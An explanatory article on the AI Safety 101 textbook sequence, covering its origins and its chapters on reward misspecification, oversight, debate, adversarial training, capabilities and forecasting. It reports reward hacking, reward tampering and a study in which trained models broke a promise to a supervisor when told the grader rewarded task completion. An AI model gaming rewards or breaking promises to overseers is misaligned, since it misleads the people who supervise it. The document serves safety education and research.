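# AI Safety 101, the textbook sequence that became the AI Safety Atlas

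## Why the text was written: AI safety courses up to 2023

AI Safety 101 is an introductory textbook on the safety of artificial intelligence. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Markov Grey published it in parts between July 2023 and May 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers discuss much of their work. Grey, who posts there as "markov", gathered the six posts on one page. That page, *AI Safety 101* (markov, 2023), describes them as a work in progress that should add up to "a complete introduction to AI Safety". The text later became the AI Safety Atlas, a free online textbook of nine chapters published by the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which Segerie directs.

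Much of the book deals with alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. Developers train modern systems on examples or reward signals rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and what a system learns may differ from what its developers intended. By 2023, research on this problem was scattered across blog posts and papers. Segerie and Grey set out to distill it, the field's term for rewriting research so that newcomers can understand it more easily.

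### The courses behind the text

The book was modelled on AI Safety Fundamentals (AISF), a course from the training organisation BlueDot Impact. The course was previously called AGI Safety Fundamentals, which is why Segerie's first posts refer to "AGISF". AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of the thinking that people can. Participants joined a small group with a facilitator and read a set of linked blog posts and papers each week. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* course began with an apparently optional unit 0 on machine learning, went through the main alignment problems and proposed remedies, and ended with careers and projects. *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, one participant's notes, lists 95 minutes of material for the week on AGI, 80 for the next week and 95 for the one after.

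AISF also shaped courses that BlueDot did not run. In a grant application on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public, Segerie and Grey reported that most AI safety courses worldwide used the AISF syllabus as their core, and gave MIT's student group as an example. Any fault in the reading list would therefore affect many courses. They also reported that BlueDot accepted roughly 200 of more than 1,200 applicants. Someone who did not get a place could still open the links, but had no facilitator to explain the readings.

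Segerie taught mostly in France. The Turing Seminar is an accredited course with talks, workshops and exercises at two selective institutions, the École normale supérieure in Paris (ENS Ulm) and ENS Paris-Saclay. Its syllabus drew loosely on AISF, and the textbook is largely adapted from the seminar. Most of the students were new to alignment but not to machine learning, which is probably why the authors aimed for a more technical book than the other introductions.

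ML4Good, short for Machine Learning for Good, is a series of intensive boot camps. Segerie, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum as Raphaël S, described it as an AGI safety camp with many programming exercises, which the French association EffiSciences organised. Participants in France and Germany read drafts of the textbook in 2023. The early text also appeared under the EffiSciences name as a curriculum titled AISF Alignment Express. The title fits Segerie's aim. He wrote the first post, *AGISF Week 4* (2023), for readers who might never open the linked resources, and promised them the "80/20" of a class session at ENS Ulm on 16 March 2023.

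### The authors

By the time of the grant application, Segerie had taught the Turing Seminar three times, taught at six ML4Good camps and facilitated an AISF group in Switzerland. He also wrote for researchers, usually as a critic. One of his essays collected the problems of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. A later research paper on the method's limitations credits that essay as its basis. On 17 August 2023, about three weeks after the first chapter of the textbook came out, he published "Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability". It argued against the usual reasons for expecting the study of neural networks' inner workings to improve safety, and it drew far more votes than any of his other LessWrong posts. He included his own criticism in the textbook too. In a passage of the first chapter headed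 "My opinion", he doubts that people can split every hard task into small independent pieces.

Grey had been a participant or facilitator in five AISF groups, written scripts for the YouTube channel Rational Animations, and worked as a distillation fellow at AI Safety Info, a website of short answers to questions about AI safety, also called Stampy. The fellows answered readers' questions, "no matter how basic or advanced" (*Stampy's AI Safety Info*, 2023), and readers could then correct the answers. Grey announced four batches of these answers on LessWrong between April and August 2023.

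The grant application lists a third author, Jeanne Salle. She had taught the Turing Seminar at ENS Ulm and run a weekly reading group on AI safety, and was doing interpretability research in a fellowship. Segerie thanked her for comments on his chapters, but none of the six LessWrong posts lists her as an author.

### The trouble with lists of links

Segerie and Grey's main criticism of existing courses was that the readings did not stand on their own. A blog post on the syllabus would assume ideas from other posts, so newcomers had to follow its links, which led to more unfamiliar ideas and more links. Segerie and Grey called this a "descending whirlpool of blog posts" and said that their students had complained to them about it.

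Detours also make reading-time estimates unreliable, since a syllabus counts only the minutes for the page it lists. Participants told Grey that the advertised times were far too low. Even without detours, an estimate depends heavily on how fast one expects a beginner to read. For example, LessWrong lists the textbook's chapter on AI capabilities as a 54-minute read, while the textbook's own estimate for newcomers is 2 hours and 40 minutes, at 100 words a minute and without the appendices. LessWrong's figure implies a pace of about 300 words a minute or more, which is fine for a novel but unrealistic for somebody learning about scaling laws for the first time.

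The authors also complained that students could not keep apart the terms "specification gaming", "reward misspecification", "reward hacking" and "proxy gaming", and gave similar lists for deception and for goals that a system learns wrongly. They added that philosophers, economists and mathematicians often reach the same insight but describe it in different words, and that established researchers also lose time to these differences in wording.

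Some of these terms overlap without meaning the same thing, and writers draw the lines differently, so a glossary of synonyms would not have fixed the problem. In BlueDot Impact's *Resources* for the second unit, reward hacking is behaviour that exploits a misspecified reward. In Grey's chapter of October 2023, it can also occur when the reward is correctly specified but the implementation has a bug. A student who read both would reasonably wonder which was right. The textbook had the problem too. In his first post, Segerie calls the text a "distillation" and then explains iterated distillation and amplification, a training method in which distillation means training a fast model to imitate the results of a slower process.

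Grey reported that about half of the participants in his AISF groups had dropped out by the fourth week, and that by the end often only two or three of the original 10 to 12 still came regularly. These are one person's observations of five groups, perhaps 50 or 60 people in total. Grey gave no attendance records, and he and Segerie were seeking funding to write an alternative to the readings. The numbers are believable for those groups, but it is much less clear whether the readings drove people away. People also quit free courses when exams start or work gets busy, and those who left without explanation are missing from the list of complaints. Separating the causes would have required running similar groups side by side, one with the links and one with a single text.

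When the authors offered students a choice between the AISF links and a single text that organised the same material, the students overwhelmingly chose the text. Their choice doesn't show how much they learned from the text.

### Research debt

Segerie and Grey described the general problem using the idea of research debt, which comes from a 2017 essay by Chris Olah and Shan Carter in the online journal Distill. Programmers take on technical debt when they use a shortcut that saves work today but makes every later change harder. Olah and Carter saw something similar in research, and LessWrong's *Distillation & Pedagogy* page reproduces their list of its forms: important ideas that lack a good explanation, ideas that are still as rough as when somebody first had them, bad terms and notation that everybody adopted early and nobody replaced, and so many papers that readers cannot tell which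 ones deserve their time.

A researcher who explains an idea badly saves some effort once, but every reader then has to work harder to understand it. Suppose that a good chapter takes 200 hours to write and saves each reader two hours. After a hundred readers, it has saved as much time as it took to write, and each further reader adds to the saving. The case for writing good explanations is therefore strongest for introductory material, which has the most readers. It also depends on the explanations being correct, since a mistake in a popular textbook reaches all those readers too.

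Segerie and Grey suspected that the debt remained because explaining other people's work brings researchers fewer citations and less prestige than new results do, but they gave no data. People in the field had already noticed the shortage of explanations. John Wentworth published a "Call For Distillers" on LessWrong in April 2022, and a distillation contest for students followed the same month.

In 2022, Grey wrote a one-page summary of every paper and post on the AISF syllabus. He shared them in a Google document, which circulated informally among AISF groups whose members wanted something shorter than the originals. Leon Lang also posted summaries of the same curriculum in September 2022. Such summaries saved time, but readers still had to work out how the forty or so pieces were connected. The textbook was meant to explain how they fit together while keeping a short version. The plan was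 for every chapter to have a one-page summary and every section a one-paragraph summary, with algorithms and proofs in appendices, so that readers could stop at whatever depth they had time for.

Other projects covered some of the same material. AI Safety Info answered individual questions. Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* had summarised new research for years, but Shah had stopped publishing it, and few beginners would read old issues. The closest alternative was a textbook by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which Segerie and Grey considered broader and less technical than theirs.

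Lists of links have advantages that the authors mostly did not discuss. An organiser can replace an outdated reading quickly, while a textbook chapter has to be rewritten, often in a field like AI. Links also let students read researchers' disagreements in their own words rather than through one interpreter. Segerie admitted in his first post that his account was "not purely agnostic".

### The six posts

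People often credit the sequence to Segerie alone. The bylines on LessWrong are more mixed:

| Post | Author | Date | Related unit in BlueDot's 2023 course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task decomposition for scalable oversight | Segerie | 25 July 2023 | 4 |
| Reward Misspecification | Grey | 18 October 2023 | 2 |
| Chapter 5.1: Debate | Segerie | 31 October 2023 | 5 |
| Chapter 5.2: Unrestricted Adversarial Training | Segerie | 31 October 2023 | 5 |
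| Capabilities: Human Level AI, What? How? and When? | Grey and Segerie | 7 March 2024 | 1 |
| AI Safety Strategies Landscape | Segerie | 9 May 2024 | none |

Segerie wrote four of the six chapters alone, a little over half of the text by LessWrong's reading-time estimates. Grey wrote or co-wrote the rest. Grey's sequence page is dated 20 October 2023, two days after his reward chapter. Segerie's first post is older than the sequence. The date of the capabilities chapter also needs qualifying, because the post is a heavily revised version of an earlier one, *AI Safety 101 : AGI*.

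The credits changed again in the Atlas. Grey and Segerie share credit for *Chapter 06* (2023), the new version of the reward chapter that Grey had posted alone, and for *Chapter 08* (2024), which covers the scalable oversight material that Segerie had posted alone. Only the strategies chapter, Segerie's *Chapter 03* (2024), still has a single author, and its acknowledgements list Grey first.

The numbering of the posts, with a 5.1 and a 5.2 but no visible 3, comes from BlueDot's course. Segerie split its fifth unit, "Adversarial techniques for scalable oversight", into one post on debate and another on adversarial training. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. The first post follows unit 4 closely and shares wording with it. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* page and Segerie's outline both introduce scalable oversight "as an approach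 to preventing reward misspecification". In October 2023 Grey still planned a third chapter on the subject of BlueDot's unit 3, goal misgeneralization, where a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one elsewhere.

By May 2024 the authors had stopped following this order. Segerie's last post first appeared as *Chapter 3 - Solutions Landscape* (2024), a survey of strategies with no equivalent among BlueDot's units. Its chapter number matches the grant application, which planned ten chapters and put solutions third, after capabilities and risks.

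Six of those ten chapters never became posts in the sequence. They cover the risk landscape, goal misgeneralization, interpretability, agent foundations (the mathematical theory of what an agent is), evaluations and governance. A text on evaluations appeared on LessWrong in February 2025, but as a separate post that linked to the Atlas. The sequence has three posts on scalable oversight but no chapter on how an AI system might cause a catastrophe.

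## The 2023 chapters on reward and oversight

Grey's reward chapter, *AI Safety 101 : Reward Misspecification*, covers training signals that don't match what designers want and efforts to get better signals from people. Segerie's three oversight posts cover cases where those efforts also fail because the task is too hard for people to judge.

### Reward, return and Goodhart's law

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a number called the reward. The reward function computes that number from the situation and the action. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time.

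A good move may pay off only much later, so comparing policies requires a way to add up future rewards. Grey uses the discounted return:

R = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy in a given situation is the expected return from following it from there on.

Designers can seldom write a formula for what they want, so they reward a proxy, something that usually correlates with it. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Grey illustrates this with a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded the number of nails, the factory made tiny, useless ones, and when they rewarded weight, it made a few huge, useless ones. Grey gives no evidence that the factory existed, but the example works just as well if it is fictional.

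The economist Charles Goodhart made a narrower claim, that a "statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone trying to control an outcome. Manheim and Garrabrant quote him in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) and add that wider readings may have left the term ambiguous. Grey uses a wide reading and says that stronger optimization makes problems more likely, sometimes abruptly. Later experiments support the general idea. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), optimizing an imperfect proxy past some point often lowered performance on the true objective, across many environments and reward functions.

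### Misspecification, hacking and tampering

Grey distinguishes three terms. Reward misspecification is a design fault in which the reward function does not capture the real objective. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high reward through a loophole, such as a misspecified reward or a bug, without doing the intended task. Reward tampering means interfering with the process that produces the reward. An agent might block a sensor, rewrite the reward function, or change the stored reward values directly, which Grey calls wireheading.

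The chapter's best-known example of reward hacking comes from Coast Runners, a boat-racing game. The developers wanted the agent to finish the race quickly, but they rewarded it for scoring points, which a boat gets by picking up items along the way, because they assumed that winning was the best way to score. The agent found that it could collect points indefinitely by circling in one spot, so it never finished the race.

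Suppose, using invented numbers, that circling earns 1 point per step forever, that finishing earns 10 points once and ends the race, and that γ is 0.99. The loop is then worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Finishing is worth 10 if the boat is already at the line and only about 6 if the line is 50 steps away, so circling is the better choice by this measure.

The obvious fixes have drawbacks. The designers could raise the prize, but it would have to exceed 100 for a boat at the line, or about 165 for a boat 50 steps away. They could also lower γ. Below 0.9, the loop is worth less than 10, so a boat at the line would finish. But the prize would be worth less than a tenth of a point to a boat 50 steps away, so that boat would keep circling.

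### Learning from people

In Grey's first group of remedies, the system learns from demonstrations, so nobody has to write the reward by hand. In behavioural cloning, engineers record what an expert does in each situation and train a model to do the same. A self-driving car, for example, can learn from a driver's steering. Copying can go wrong in two ways. A person may skip questions because the answers are common sense, and a model that copies this habit has to make up what it doesn't know. A model that notices more than the person did must ignore the extra information to remain a faithful copy.

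Inverse reinforcement learning aims to infer an expert's reward function from their behaviour. The usual methods assume that the expert acts optimally, but people don't. The same behaviour also fits many reward functions, including one that gives zero for everything, because any behaviour is optimal under it. In a cooperative version, the person actively teaches the system. Grey also presents Paul Christiano's argument that the problem would stay hard even if we knew what a person would do in every situation. To do better than that person, a system needs to know which of their actions were mistakes, and predicting their actions accurately isn't enough to identify these.

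The other remedies use feedback. People can often recognize good work that they could not produce. In the standard example, a person watched pairs of clips of a simulated robot attempting a backflip and picked the better one each time. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices. A reward function that took two hours to write by hand produced a less elegant flip.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this idea to language models. Developers first train a model to predict internet text, then fine-tune it on answers that people have written. Next, people rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

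The reward model is still a proxy, so RLHF does not remove the problem. People can also misjudge what they see. In one experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the evaluators. Grey classifies this as reward hacking, although by the chapter's definitions it could also count as tampering with an input. Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaces some human ratings with ratings by an AI that follows written principles. Grey expects it to scale better because it needs less human supervision, but to share some of RLHF's weaknesses.

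Two requests in the LessWrong comments concerned these remedies. One was for a 2022 paper on over-optimized reward models, in which Gao and colleagues measured how true reward rises and then falls as training optimizes a proxy for it. The other was for a 2023 paper in which Skalse and colleagues showed that feedback can preserve strictly more information about a reward function than imitation does. For example, watching a driver who always goes home by the safe road shows that the safe road is best, but not whether a ditch is worse than a river. Feedback that compares the two directly can show which is worse.

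Grey added neither paper to the text or the source list in the Effective Altruism Forum copy. The omissions matter somewhat because students read that over-optimization happens but see no measurement of it in a reward model, which Gao and colleagues provide. They also miss a good reason, given by Skalse and colleagues, why the field moved from imitation to feedback.

### Does a trained agent pursue reward?

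A third comment did change the chapter. Grey had originally written that once reward becomes an agent's objective, the agent will do everything it can to maximize it. A reader called this ambiguous or wrong, citing Alex Turner's 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", which argues that reward reinforces whatever behaviour preceded it, so the trained agent need not have any notion of reward. The reader suggested writing instead that a proxy reward that reinforces undesired behaviour will teach the AI to do things we don't want, and Grey adopted this wording almost unchanged.

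The chapter does not include the explanation. Grey replied that an earlier draft had a subsection on the objection, which he had moved to a chapter on goal misgeneralization, but that chapter never became part of the sequence. The overview of the reinforcement learning section still lists a discussion of the difference between an agent's objectives and its rewards, but the section does not contain one. Students can find Turner's essay through the source list, though the textbook was meant to spare them from following links.

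A 2026 study complicates the objection. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from several stages of one training run, without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. The opposing preferences matter because a model might otherwise adopt the grader's style on the assumption that users like it too. The researchers then counted how often each copy used each style.

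Later stages sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. Preferences between parties other than the grader changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The team also tried documents about honesty. In the test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then could finish its task only by using it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives these rates of broken promises:

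| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model's honesty in this test therefore depended heavily on what the documents said about the grader. The trend in coding style was clear on only two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two, and the researchers don't know why. They also checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified the right one. But on three of four tests, it showed a model trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader. The direction of the trend is probably more reliable than the size of any one gap.

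None of this refutes Turner. Højmark and colleagues cite him for the point that a model can earn high reward without representing reward, and they count a model as reward-seeking only to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its actions. Grey's original sentence was too strong as a claim about all agents, and the replacement still holds. But a student who took the objection to mean that trained models never pursue reward would now be wrong. Models may also pursue things other than reward itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several closely related motives that are about as plausible.

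### Splitting a task into pieces

RLHF needs people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *AGISF Week 4*, Segerie asks what to do when they can't. He begins with sandwiching, a way to test oversight methods while experts can still check the results. Non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts then judge how well the supervision worked. In one trial with multiple-choice questions, the non-experts did fairly well overall but were very confident in some wrong answers.

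His first candidate method is task decomposition. Someone who knows no physics could not answer a research question about supersymmetry in 15 minutes working alone. But they could have 100 assistants who each research a smaller question for 15 minutes, and each assistant could have 100 more, which puts 10,000 people in the second layer. This is iterated amplification, and it rests on the hypothesis that small contributions from people who cannot see the whole problem can add up to a solution.

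Running such an organization for every question would be far too expensive. Iterated distillation and amplification therefore trains a model to imitate the group's answers quickly, gives people copies of that model as assistants, and repeats the process. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, improved similarly. Its search through possible moves found better play than its network's first guess, and the network then learned to imitate the search. The method is meant to exceed human ability without maximizing a crude reward. This works only if amplification and distillation both preserve alignment at every round, and if at least some people can keep amplifying to any level of ability.

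Segerie cites a good deal of evidence that splitting tasks improves models' performance. On five toy problems, a system that learned only from small pieces did about as well as one trained directly on the answers. OpenAI had a model summarize a book page by page and then summarize the summaries, and most of the results were good. Prompting GPT-3 to solve a list of easier subproblems first raised its score on one test from 16.2% to 99.7%. But these results are mostly about capability, and they don't show that alignment survives repeated rounds, which the safety argument depends on. Segerie notes that the book summaries could miss the overall plot, and that a model's step-by-step explanation may not reflect the real reason for its answer.

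His own arguments about whether decomposition can work are uneven. In its favour, he points out that humanity reached the moon, though no individual could have. But the engineers had years to learn the context, which is very different from working for 15 minutes without it. Against it, he mentions that Garry Kasparov beat a large online team of amateurs at chess in 1999. But that team voted on moves for the whole position, so the game was more a test of crowds than of decomposition. He also argues that some tasks must be done in sequence, since sorting n items takes at least log(n) consecutive steps. But log(n) grows so slowly that a million items need only about 20 steps, which makes sorting a good example of a task that does split up.

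The post also covers process supervision, which rewards a model for each step of its reasoning instead of for its final answer. OpenAI found that this improved performance in mathematics but required much more human labelling. The idea now has another argument in its favour, because Højmark and colleagues suspect that rewarding outcomes is the main cause of reward-seeking. It's less clear that step-by-step rewards would avoid the problem, since a model could also learn to write whatever steps the grader rewards.

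### Debate

Segerie's debate post covers a method that doesn't require people to split up the task themselves. In the original proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question. A human then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and only one can win. The argument is that judging a debate is easier than taking part in it, just as an amateur who can't evaluate a professional's move in Go can still see who won the game. If the agents keep narrowing their disagreement, they should reach a claim simple enough for a person to check.

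Debate works only if true arguments tend to be more persuasive, an assumption Segerie calls questionable. He adds that debate needs more computation than training a model to answer directly, and that it may do nothing about a model that has learned the wrong goal.

The original paper had only toy experiments. In 2019 Beth Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues at OpenAI tried debates between people on hard physics questions, with judges who were not experts. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, so the team made both sides argue about one explicit claim at a time. When debaters exploited vague wording, the team let opponents question several copies of a debater who could not communicate with one another, and quote any inconsistencies. These changes did not stop a dishonest debater from building a long argument with an error that the honest debater could not find. Honest arguments can be long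 too, so the judge could not reliably tell honest arguments from dishonest ones.

Segerie reports mixed results with language models. In a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, people found many more flaws in summaries when a model supplied critiques. But the models could detect flaws that they failed to put into words, and this gap did not shrink in larger models. Parrish and colleagues gave people two rounds of arguments about difficult reading questions, but the arguments didn't help them choose the right answer.

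In the Saunders study, a win rate of 0.54 means that people preferred the revised answer in 54% of comparisons, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. Segerie mistakenly writes that they judged the revised answer 54% better on average. No reader seems to have corrected this in the comments, since markov's sequence page lists none on any of the three oversight posts, compared with four on the reward chapter.

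By 2025 the central conditions were still assumptions. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) describes debate as relying on true arguments being easier to defend, and amplification as relying on people's ability to split complex tasks safely. Some researchers are trying to remove the human bottleneck. In *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, a model learns to split tasks and is rewarded when a weaker model's partial answers combine into a correct whole. A central question for that project is whether good behaviour on the parts implies good behaviour on the whole, much the same worry as with the 100 assistants. For debate, the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* explains how to break an argument for a system's safety into separate assumptions that researchers can test.

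### Searching for failures

Segerie's last oversight post is about situations that might never come up in a model's training. Neural networks can fail on inputs that look harmless. In a famous example, tiny changes to a photo of a panda turned a classifier's 57.7% confidence in "panda" into 99.3% confidence in "gibbon". Unrestricted adversarial training allows any input, not just slight alterations like this one. An adversary, human or AI, looks for inputs on which the model misbehaves, developers add them to the training data, and the search starts again. If a strong adversary eventually finds no more such inputs, there is some reason to expect good behaviour in rare situations too.

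The method therefore depends on an adversary that can produce realistic failures, even on complex tasks. Language models can partly fill this role. In a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues, one model wrote prompts meant to provoke another, and a classifier flagged harmful replies.

Redwood Research tested how much adversarial training helps. It built a classifier to catch text in which somebody gets injured, and gave people a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The classifier missed almost nothing on ordinary text. After adversarial training, a person with the tool needed 26 minutes to find a failure, up from 13. The team had hoped to make failures many times harder to find, and Segerie calls the result rather negative. He also cites simple strategies that beat a superhuman Go program. Their success suggests that greater ability alone does not remove such weaknesses.

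In Christiano's thought experiment, a model behaves badly only when its input contains the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor. The adversary could understand this trigger perfectly and still be unable to write the input, so even a very good search might fail. Christiano's answer is relaxed adversarial training, where the adversary only has to describe a situation in which the model would misbehave, and training penalizes the model for that. But if the descriptions can be too loose, the adversary can always name some state of the network that would cause harm, even if no real input could produce it. Finding useful descriptions also requires interpretability, which Segerie had criticized at length two and a half months earlier.

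## The 2024 chapters on capabilities, risks and strategies

Grey first covered how capable AI systems might become, and how soon, in his 2023 post *AI Safety 101 : AGI*. He aimed to keep each chapter to 40 to 60 minutes, and wrote that he was not happy with the part on takeoff, the course AI development might take once systems become very powerful. In March 2024, he and Segerie replaced the post with a much longer chapter.

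The new version adds a survey of what AI could do in 2024, an introduction to forecasting, and appendices on experts' predictions and on objections to language models. A separate chapter on risks covers most of the arguments about why capable AI might be dangerous. The new version also corrects a mistake about how developers train foundation models, the large general models they later adapt to particular tasks. The 2023 post called the method semi-supervised learning, which mixes labelled and unlabelled examples. The correct term is self-supervised learning, where a model predicts one part of its data from the rest and needs no labels.

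### Capabilities and (t,n)-AGI

Both versions use the term "capabilities", meaning what a system can do, rather than "intelligence". The 2023 post takes its argument for this choice from Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind. People disagree about what intelligence is, associate it with consciousness, and dismiss new achievements as not showing the "true" kind. None of this affects whether a system could carry out a cyberattack. In the 2024 text, markov adds propensity, a model's tendency to use its capabilities harmfully. A model might be very good at deceiving people but seldom do it.

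The change of vocabulary avoids some pointless arguments, but the capabilities that matter most are still hard to measure. A multiple-choice exam can measure knowledge of chemistry, whereas persuasion and deception need specialised tests and a good deal of judgement, as Grey and Segerie acknowledge.

For overall ability, they use a scale that the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed in May 2023. A system is a t-AGI if it outperforms a human expert who has time t for the same task, and a (t,n)-AGI if it outperforms n experts working for that time. The 2024 chapter gives these examples:

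| Time | What the AI would do better than an expert |
|---|---|
| One second | Recognize objects in images, answer trivia questions |
| One minute | Answer questions about a short text, look up facts |
| One hour | Sit exams, do most tasks in white-collar jobs, conduct therapy |
| One day | Negotiate business deals, develop new apps |
| One month | Found a startup, write an operating system |
| One year | Basically everything |

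On this scale, superintelligence would be something like a (one year, eight billion)-AGI, which could outperform all of humanity working together for a year.

As Grey and Segerie word it, the definition requires only that an AI beat people at "some cognitive task", so a pocket calculator would count as a one-second AGI. The examples make sense only if the AI has to beat people at most tasks of a given length. They also point out that the scale ignores how many copies of an AI are running. A thousand one-minute AGIs might together count as a one-hour AGI if they could divide up an hour's work. Segerie's first oversight post left open the same question of whether tasks can be split up this way.

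Grey and Segerie rated the systems of late 2023 as one-second AGIs nearing one minute, with one hour perhaps a few years away. They also quote an informal estimate that people need about three minutes per problem to be as useful as GPT-4 as a source of trusted high-quality labour. That suggests a slightly higher rating, but only for one kind of work, and the scale is supposed to cover most kinds.

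A LessWrong commenter thought that "a few years" was too brief a treatment of a key point. They expected one-hour AGI before 2027, quite likely in 2025, and thought systems at about that level could start to improve themselves. They also set up a prediction market on the question.

The closest thing to a test of these forecasts comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes about half the time. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, models could already do most tasks that take people seconds, and their time horizons had grown to hours and were about to reach a day. This fits the commenter's forecast well. It also fits the chapter's, but "a few years" from late 2023 is vague enough to include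 2026, which is a good reason to prefer forecasts with dates.

Still, a model with a time horizon of several hours isn't necessarily a one-hour AGI. METR's tasks come mostly from software work, while the one-hour tier includes therapy and medical diagnosis. Succeeding at a task half the time is also a lower standard than outperforming an expert.

### Scaling laws

The case for expecting more capable systems depends largely on scaling laws. These are fitted formulas that relate a model's loss (its average error in predicting text) to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the amount of training data, and the computation used in training, or compute. Data is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. One reader pointed out that the chapter used "loss" and "weights" before explaining them. The textbook was meant to close gaps of this kind, and the reader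 was told that explanations would be added.

Grey and Segerie give a general formula in which performance equals a constant multiplied by powers of compute, model size and data size. This is a poor summary. Anyone who chooses the size of a model and its data has largely chosen the compute too, so the three aren't independent. The formula also implies that making the model bigger would keep helping at the same rate even if the data never grew. DeepMind's 2022 paper on scaling fitted a sum instead:

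L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. With D fixed, a larger model shrinks only the middle term, so the gains eventually run out.

A developer with more compute has to decide how to divide it between a larger model and more data. OpenAI's 2020 paper favoured larger models. In markov's summary, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5 times larger and use about 2 times the data, and one with a hundred times the compute should make the model 25 times larger and use 4 times the data. DeepMind tested this by training models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets, with the smaller models training for longer. It concluded that model size and data should grow equally, so with a hundred times the compute, both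 should be ten times larger.

DeepMind then built a model called Chinchilla to compare with its earlier model Gopher. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for every token, which allows a rough check of the chapter's statement that both used the same compute:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Approximate compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP |
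| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |

The budgets differ by about 17%, which is close enough to call them "the same". Chinchilla was better on almost every measure despite being a quarter of Gopher's size, which shows that Gopher was too large for its data. The evidence for the even split comes from the nine budgets, because comparing two models at one budget can't show how the best balance changes as budgets grow.

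It is harder to see why a small fall in loss should matter, and an appendix offers an exercise on it. In a sentence of about 20 tokens about Janelle and her ice cream, a weak model can't tell whether the next pronoun should be "he" or "she" and gives each a probability of 50%. Grey and Segerie calculate a loss of 2 bits when the model is wrong, halve it because the model is wrong half the time, and divide by 20 to get 0.05 bits per token. The answer is right but the working is wrong, because a model that gives the correct word a probability of 50% always loses 1 bit on that word, which averages 0.05 bits over 20 tokens. They conclude that a model within 0.05 bits of the best possible loss should understand subtler things than pronouns. That is plausible for things that come up often, but a model could misunderstand something that matters once in 10,000 tokens with almost no increase in its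 average loss.

### Biological anchors

To forecast when scaling could produce transformative AI, the chapter relies on a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Transformative AI means AI that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, asked how much computation it took to "train" one, and estimated when a developer could afford that much.

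Since nobody knows how to count a brain's training, she used six different answers, called biological anchors. The chapter follows a summary of her report by the research group Epoch AI so closely that it describes the state of machine learning "at the time of writing (May 2022)", almost two years before its own publication. Epoch's figures are:

| Anchor | What it assumes AI will need | Median FLOP | Weight |
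|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation of one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short, but with feedback taking up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | As for short, but with feedback taking up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
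| Evolution | The computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. The chapter leaves out the other 10%, which Cotra kept for the possibility that all six anchors are too low. Its weights for the short and long horizons match Epoch's, which makes them second-hand. Rohin Shah warned in the Alignment Newsletter that the numbers in Cotra's draft were still changing, so a textbook quoting exact weights should have taken them from the report itself.

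The arithmetic for the lifetime anchor is wrong. Grey and Segerie multiply 86 billion neurons by 1,000 operations a second over 32 years, or about a billion seconds. This comes to roughly 9 × 10²² operations, but they give the result as about 10²⁷, more than 10,000 times as much.

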